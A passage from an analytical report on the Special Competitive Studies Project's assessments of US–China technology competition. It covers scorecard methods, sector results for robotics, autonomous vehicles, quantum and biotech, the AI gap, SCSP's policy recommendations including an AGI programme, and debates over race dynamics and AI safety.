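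SCSP gives no numbers for the three levels of importance, so suppose that high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. Take a category with one metric at each level, on which the United States scores 4, 3 and 5 and China scores 5, 4 and 2. The category scores are:

- United States: (3×4 + 2×3 + 1×5) ÷ 6 = 3.83
- China: (3×5 + 2×4 + 1×2) ÷ 6 = 4.17

China leads. Now suppose the analysts decide that the third metric deserves high importance too:

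- United States: (3×4 + 2×3 + 3×5) ÷ 8 = 4.13
- China: (3×5 + 2×4 + 3×2) ÷ 8 = 3.63

The United States now leads by a wider margin than China did, though no score has changed. Real scorecards have more metrics, which should make any single weight less important. But in the second step, a low weight can mean either that a metric matters little or that analysts distrust the data. China restricts data on some of its most sensitive technologies, so a metric could lose weight where it would be most informative. The trend depends on how many metrics are moving each way, not how far, so two small Chinese gains outweigh one large American gain when the metrics are equally important.

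SCSP acknowledges that classified sources might show more than the open ones it uses, that Chinese data may be missing, wrong or estimated, and that expert judgement makes the scores partly subjective. To try to limit this subjectivity, it consults several experts, gives them a fixed rubric and asks them to judge only single metrics. It does not calculate an overall score, because that would require weighting the categories. Instead, analysts name an overall winner based on how many categories each country leads and by how much. These precautions are sensible, but they do not justify SCSP's description of the results as "objective rankings".

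### The 2026 results

By late November 2026, SCSP had published scorecards for five technologies. *State of Competition* (2026) lists robotics, autonomous vehicles, quantum, biotechnology and small modular reactors (compact nuclear reactors meant for factory production). It has no scorecard for AI, which is surprising given how much of SCSP's case rests on AI.

China's clearest lead is in robotics. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* gives the United States a narrow lead in innovation, mainly because of the software that controls robots, and puts China ahead in the other four categories. China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and each robot in use generates data and helps lower the cost of the next. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, likewise argues in *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind*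 (2026) that scale and learning effects across the industry make an early lead "difficult to overcome". Of the five scorecards, this one best fits the thesis that the contest will be decided between 2025 and 2030. Even so, much of the market is still open. SCSP reported in January 2025 that only 4 per cent of Chinese manufacturers had reached the leading edge of automation and digital production as of 2022.

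The United States leads in autonomous vehicle innovation and is extending that lead. According to SCSP's *The Autonomous Vehicle Crossroads*, cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, travel about 20 million miles per airbag deployment, compared with 6.2 million for cars run by China's Baidu. But a Chinese robotaxi costs about $40,000 to build, while an American one costs at least $130,000. China leads in industrial capacity, talent and national leverage. SCSP rates the market category as contested and steady, although it writes in its summary that the United States is falling behind in everything except innovation.

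In August 2025, SCSP still gave the United States a "tenuous lead" in autonomous vehicles, according to its *Publications*, even though Chinese companies had driven 149 million autonomous miles and American companies 106 million. By April 2026, SCSP described the United States as losing the race. Eight months is a short time for a lead to change hands, so SCSP's new method, which has separate categories for supply chains and government strategy, probably explains part of the reversal.

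In small modular reactors, as in robotics, SCSP puts the United States ahead in innovation and China ahead in the other four categories. It also judges that China is turning designs into working reactors faster.

In quantum, by contrast, SCSP's *The Quantum Competition* (2026) puts the United States ahead in every category except national leverage. American organisations had deployed between 39 and 73 quantum computers by 2025, against roughly 15 to 18 in China, though the true Chinese number may be higher. The American lead is shrinking. China's share of the most-cited quantum papers has doubled to about 23 per cent, while the American share has stayed at 35. SCSP says there may be "no single moment of victory or defeat" in quantum, only gradual shifts. That view is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the thesis that 2025–2030 will be decisive.

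SCSP also puts the United States ahead in biotechnology, where it is stronger in innovation, commercialisation and talent. China's strengths are manufacturing and a coordinated state strategy, which SCSP thinks could shift the balance by 2030. Other assessments describe a similar split but rate American science lower. Cure (2026), a health-innovation organisation, surveyed 117 senior people in industry and universities. According to Semafor's *China rapidly catching up with US in biotech*, they considered the two countries level in scientific discovery. They put China ahead in manufacturing and clinical development, and the United States ahead in talent and in bringing research to market. The Carnegie Endowment found in July 2026 that, within biomanufacturing, Western producers lead in high-margin products and China leads in bulk ones. Carnegie expects China to be better placed as new uses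 appear.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body created by Congress, has set an earlier deadline for biotechnology. It warned in April 2025 that policymakers had three years to keep or regain the lead, and it returned to the subject that December in *The Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025). Its deadline falls in 2028, two years before SCSP's window closes. Both dates are defensible, but the difference suggests that they reflect how urgently the two organizations want action more than a forecast of when the contest will end.

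The United States leads in innovation in all five technologies, and China leads in national leverage in at least four. China's lead partly reflects the category's emphasis on strategy and coordination, on which a centralised state with five-year plans will tend to score well whether or not the plans work. The split between invention and production is more informative because it fits the technologies' stages of development. The United States leads overall in quantum, which is still largely in the laboratory, and China leads in robots, which are already in factories. If the stage of development explains the split, China could take the lead in quantum once the machines are ready for mass production, which SCSP estimates will be in the 2030s.

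### Why independent rankings disagree

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, puts China first in 66 of the 74 technologies in its research tracker. Harvard's Belfer Center puts the United States first in all five sectors of its index, and considers biotechnology the sector where China could overtake it soonest, as NBC DFW reported. ASPI's tracker measures research, so the two rankings can both be right.

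ASPI ranks countries by their share of the most highly cited research papers. Those shares are a useful early sign of where expertise is building up, but a poor guide to manufacturing ability. ASPI's 2024 ranking put China first in research on designing and making advanced chips, though Chinese companies are well behind in that industry.

Belfer combines several kinds of evidence, including funding and skilled people, but covers only AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum. It leaves out batteries, drones, 5G and robots, where China is strongest. In the areas both organisations cover, SCSP's January 2025 ratings were similar. SCSP put the United States ahead in chips, quantum and synthetic biology, and did not put China ahead in any of the shared areas. Most of the disagreement about who is winning overall is therefore about which technologies to count.

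SCSP's *Answering the Call* justifies the Tech Scorecard by arguing that many indices measure "only one piece of the puzzle", such as investment or research. That describes ASPI's tracker fairly, but not Belfer's index. A broader measure is also not necessarily better for every purpose. For predicting where China will be strong in ten years, research papers may be more useful than a weighted average of many measures.

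### The gap in AI

SCSP had evidence on both sides when it called AI contested in January 2025. Private investment in American AI had been almost nine times the Chinese figure in 2023, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model, V3, that reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still shows the United States far ahead of China in private investment, but puts the best American model less than 3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. That percentage is calculated from ratings based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary, the percentage does not measure how much more capable the American model is.

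*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, uses benchmark scores to calculate how far open models trail the best closed models available to the public. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking, according to the title of its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A model can evidently come close on general tests and still be well behind at hacking, a skill that matters more to a defence ministry than to most businesses.

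Both comparisons measure the gap between open and closed models, which is a proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese. The actual US–China gap could be smaller if a Chinese laboratory has a better model that it keeps closed. It is more likely to be larger, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

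On these measures, the United States still leads China in AI by some months, but China has stayed close enough to make that lead precarious. Even a lead this short could be decisive if AI research compounds, but China's lag should then start to lengthen. The lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be at least four times the one Raschka measured.

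## What SCSP recommends and what governments have done

SCSP believes the United States already has most of what it needs to stay ahead, including leading universities and deep capital markets, but has no way of directing these strengths towards national goals. Its recommendations are therefore mostly about organisation. The US government has since adopted several policies that SCSP favours, especially on chips, but has not created the new institutions at the centre of SCSP's plan.

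### The six challenges of 2022

SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda*, a chapter of the 2022 report, sets out six challenges:

1. **Innovation:** choosing the technologies that matter most and planning how to lead in them.
2. **Economy:** rebuilding American industry through a "techno-industrial strategy".
3. **AI governance:** protecting people's rights without holding back innovation.
4. **Foreign policy:** working with allies to offer other countries an alternative to Chinese networks and services.
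5. **Defence:** regaining a clear technical advantage over China's armed forces.
6. **Intelligence:** using new technology to learn more, and faster, about rivals.

The thesis about 2025–2030 depends mainly on innovation and the economy, because that is where SCSP expects countries to win or lose the next technology platforms. It complains that Washington recognised the strategic importance of 5G, chips and AI too late, and has been playing "whack-a-mole" ever since. SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* describes a process for acting earlier, with four main steps:

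- **Scan:** volunteers from venture capital firms, universities, banks and technology companies tell the government what they see coming.
- **Choose:** officials ask how important a technology could become, how well placed China is, and what American companies will achieve without help.
- **Plan:** officials write an action plan for each chosen technology, with an ambitious goal and the policies, infrastructure and skilled people it requires. One "national mission manager" answers for the result.
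- **Fund:** the government combines public money with private investment and philanthropy to pay for the plan.

SCSP sets no minimum score that a technology must reach. This leaves room for judgement, but officials could also use the same questions to justify almost any technology they favour.

SCSP wants a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president or a new presidential assistant. The council would write the plans and oversee the mission managers. A separate Office of Global Competition Analysis, outside the White House, would compare the United States with its rivals. SCSP wants to protect the office's analysts from political pressure and keep them in their jobs when presidents change. It also suggests a non-profit forum, chartered by Congress, for companies that are reluctant to share information directly with the government.

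SCSP argues that existing bodies cannot do this work. Daily crises crowd out long-range planning at the National Security Council, and the White House science office lacks the authority to make other departments act. The institute that supports the science office had only 40 full-time staff in 2020. These are fair criticisms, but a new council could have the same problems. SCSP points out that Congress created a National Space Council in 1989, which was then inactive from 1993 to 2017. A technology council's influence would likewise depend on each president's support.

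The techno-industrial strategy has five parts: digital infrastructure, a skilled workforce that includes people from abroad, factories for critical inputs such as chips, continued leadership in finance, and measures against Chinese technology theft and subsidies. Infrastructure and training are the safest investments because they would help technologies spread through the economy even if nothing decisive happens by 2030.

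SCSP recommends that government regulate AI sector by sector, rely mainly on existing agencies, concentrate on uses with serious consequences, and use tools other than regulation as well. This approach works well for a program that screens loan applications, which a banking regulator can examine, but less well for the general-purpose models that became popular soon afterwards. One such model may write software, give medical advice and help a hacker, and no existing agency covers all three. President Biden's order of October 2023 partly filled this gap by requiring developers to report on their most powerful models regardless of use, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

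SCSP's military concept, Offset-X, is named after earlier US efforts to offset larger Soviet forces with technology. It calls for dispersed forces linked by networks, closer cooperation between people and machines, better software, and equipment that allies can share. SCSP also wants intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign technology and use openly available data more quickly.

### From moonshots to an AGI programme

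In its 2024 *Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP proposed a national programme, or "moonshot", for each major technology. The goals included fusion pilot plants on the grid within a decade, 500 leading-edge factories, and Medshield, a permanent defence against new diseases. SCSP also wanted federal research spending to rise from 0.73 per cent of GDP in 2022 to 1 per cent by 2030. For AGI it asked only for a task force, which would study how close the technology was, prepare workers and schools for it, propose rules against misuse, and coordinate with allies.

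Eight months later SCSP wanted much more. In the AGI memo from SCSP's *Memos to the President*, it asked the government to fund several parallel programmes, on the model of the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI for national security. Its main requests were:

- **A government AGI cluster** on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge and the president's AI czar overseeing the project.
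- **A six-month steering committee** of scientists and technologists, reporting to the president, to start the programmes.
- **A small strategy team** in the vice president's office for the longer term.
- **New sources of money**, including a national infrastructure bank that would offer loans, guarantees and equity.
- **Options for attack**, so that the president could "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned against the United States.
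- **Stronger protection**, including strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, and compulsory cybersecurity standards.

SCSP gave no budget for its plan. It called the plan affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game", but in the same month OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. SCSP also left open how far the government should control private laboratories. More seriously, the memo contains no proposal for research on keeping AGI under human control.

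In March 2026, SCSP launched the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy. Bajraktari co-chairs it with two senators, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Ben Ray Luján, according to PostQuantum's *SCSP Launches Bipartisan Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy* (2026). The commission's 14 members are to write a national strategy covering the industrial base, secure algorithms, and the combination of quantum with ordinary computers, according to Quantum Computing Report's *SCSP Launches Bipartisan Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy (CUSP)* (2026).

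The USCC had urged Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 the previous November, before SCSP called for such a strategy, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for ‘Quantum First’ National Goal by 2030* (2025). A separate commission at CSIS recommends doubling federal investment in quantum. If Congress does spend more, it will be hard to attribute the increase to any one of the three.

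### What Washington adopted

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, the largest measure that SCSP supported, in August 2022, before SCSP published its report that year. The act included $52 billion for the chip industry. Many of its science provisions go back to a bill that Young and others introduced in 2020, before SCSP existed. The report could not have influenced the act, though Schmidt may have done so personally, as the Tech Transparency Project found.

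Four days after the report came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, congratulated SCSP at its summit and announced a change in export policy (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it would now seek "as large of a lead as possible".

The timing makes SCSP look more influential than it probably was. Most of the speech listed things the administration had already done, and Sullivan had told a similar story of American complacency and lost chip factories at an NSCAI event in July 2021 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* described some of the 2022 speech as "old, even well-worn" and some of it as new. The new chip controls followed on 7 October, less than four weeks after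 SCSP's report, but they were so complicated that officials must have been working on them before the report came out.

The October 2022 rule restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department tightened it in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just within the limits, and again in 2024. Policy became less consistent in 2025, when the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, a decision that is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead.

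The government has since moved to close another gap, which let Chinese laboratories use chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). This is close to what SCSP has long argued for, though many others in Washington have too.

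SCSP has had much less success with the new institutions it recommends. NSCAI proposed the Technology Competitiveness Council in 2021, and members of Congress introduced bills for the council and the analysis office in mid-2022, before SCSP's report, but neither passed. A 2023 Senate bill for the analysis office, the Global Technology Leadership Act, also failed. SCSP repeated both proposals in 2024, but there is no public sign that either body existed by December 2026.

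Like SCSP, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race with China. It promises faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, secure data centres for the military and better enforcement of chip controls. These measures may not reflect SCSP's influence, since many companies and think tanks wanted the same things and the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan. The plan does not include a state programme to build AGI. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The USCC had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI before SCSP did, as its leading recommendation to Congress in November 2024.

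SCSP has also failed to get the research money it wanted. Its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule* (2026) noted that federal spending on AI research was still well below NSCAI's $32 billion target. SCSP, which had asked for a long-term national strategy four years earlier, wrote the response to defend the stability of ordinary research funding. It opposed a rule that would have political appointees review research grants and let agencies cancel them when priorities changed.

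SCSP has access to powerful people. Gallagher (2023), who chaired the House committee on competition with China, told its summit in *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks* that he was "always impressed" by its work. But on the public record, the only major initiative SCSP clearly caused is its own quantum commission. It has probably helped policies that others also wanted gain respectability in both parties, though this effect is very hard to measure.

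### Whether governments can choose technologies

Critics of industrial policy argue that officials choose technologies badly, and Japan's Fifth Generation project supports their argument. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers on specialised hardware, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook that hardware. The United States, alarmed by the Japanese plan, spent about $1 billion on a rival programme, Strategic Computing, which also failed to produce machine intelligence.

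SCSP prefers to cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines. In each case the government was the main customer and knew what would count as success. The same is true of some of SCSP's goals, such as a working fusion plant, but not of leadership in batteries or robots, where companies must keep winning customers on price and quality.

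SCSP can reply that private investors also make mistakes and aren't paid to worry about a blockade of Taiwan. Its process also includes them, and Operation Warp Speed shows the value of backing several approaches at once. The CHIPS Act has had mixed results so far. The Taiwanese company TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, but Intel has postponed its large Ohio plant to 2030 or later.

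Like NSCAI, the quantum commission takes advice from companies that could gain from its recommendations, including IonQ, IBM and Google, according to The Quantum Insider's *SCSP Announces Launch of The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy*. SCSP's proposed analysis office could have provided a check on such advice, but Washington has subsidies in place without the independent analysts SCSP wanted to guide them.

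### Whether declaring a race makes AI more dangerous

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has made the main case against race rhetoric. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can create fear and discourage careful debate even if nobody is racing. A real race can lead developers to neglect safety, or governments to fight. Victory can give the winner too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Transformer, doubted that China was racing to superintelligence. He argued that the American belief in such a race could help bring it about.

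*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how rivalry can reduce safety. Two teams differ in capability by a known gap, Δ. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which slows it down and is subtracted from its capability. The team with the higher result wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad each team would find a safe victory by the other, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

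The leading team then chooses a level of care equal to the gap divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the other team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's AI is safe half the time. If enmity rises to 1, it is safe a fifth of the time. Doubling the gap to 0.4 then raises the chance of safety to two-fifths.

The model partly supports both sides. Hostile rhetoric makes AI more dangerous if it increases enmity, but export controls could make AI safer if they widen the lead. The point about export controls is SCSP's best reply, but it holds only if the leader gives up some of its lead to work on safety, and the AGI memo contains no plan to do so.

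*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt published with Hendrycks and Wang two months after the memo, gives a different reason for restraint. It warns that rivals would see a Manhattan Project for superintelligence as a bid for permanent domination and would try to stop it. China could steal the project's secrets, sabotage its training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. Schmidt and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter every country from such a bid. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

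SCSP and *Superintelligence Strategy* both favour keeping dangerous AI away from hostile groups, and SCSP's options for attacking foreign AGI systems resemble the sabotage that the paper describes. But they conflict on the crash programme, and *Superintelligence Strategy* has the better argument. Even if SCSP wanted only useful AGI, and not the far more powerful systems that might follow, which are the paper's subject, China would have little reason to trust that distinction, since SCSP had promised a century of American dominance. A cluster on a known military base would also be an obvious target. Schmidt has not publicly reconciled the two positions.

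### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The two governments agreed in 2026 to talk about AI despite their rivalry. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the same month that the new rule on remote access to chips took effect.

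The results of the Shenzhen meeting are vague. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. The two countries can evidently hold talks while competing, but they have not yet made detailed commitments that either side could check.

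SCSP's position on contacts with Beijing has hardened. In 2022 it wanted a new relationship with Beijing to reduce the risk of escalation. In 2024 it wrote that "constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive", meaning that Washington spent too much time imagining how its actions might provoke a rival. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, gives a reason to keep considering how US actions might be read. In a crisis simulation he helped organise, the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

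An incident channel could help correct that kind of mistake if both governments use it when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.
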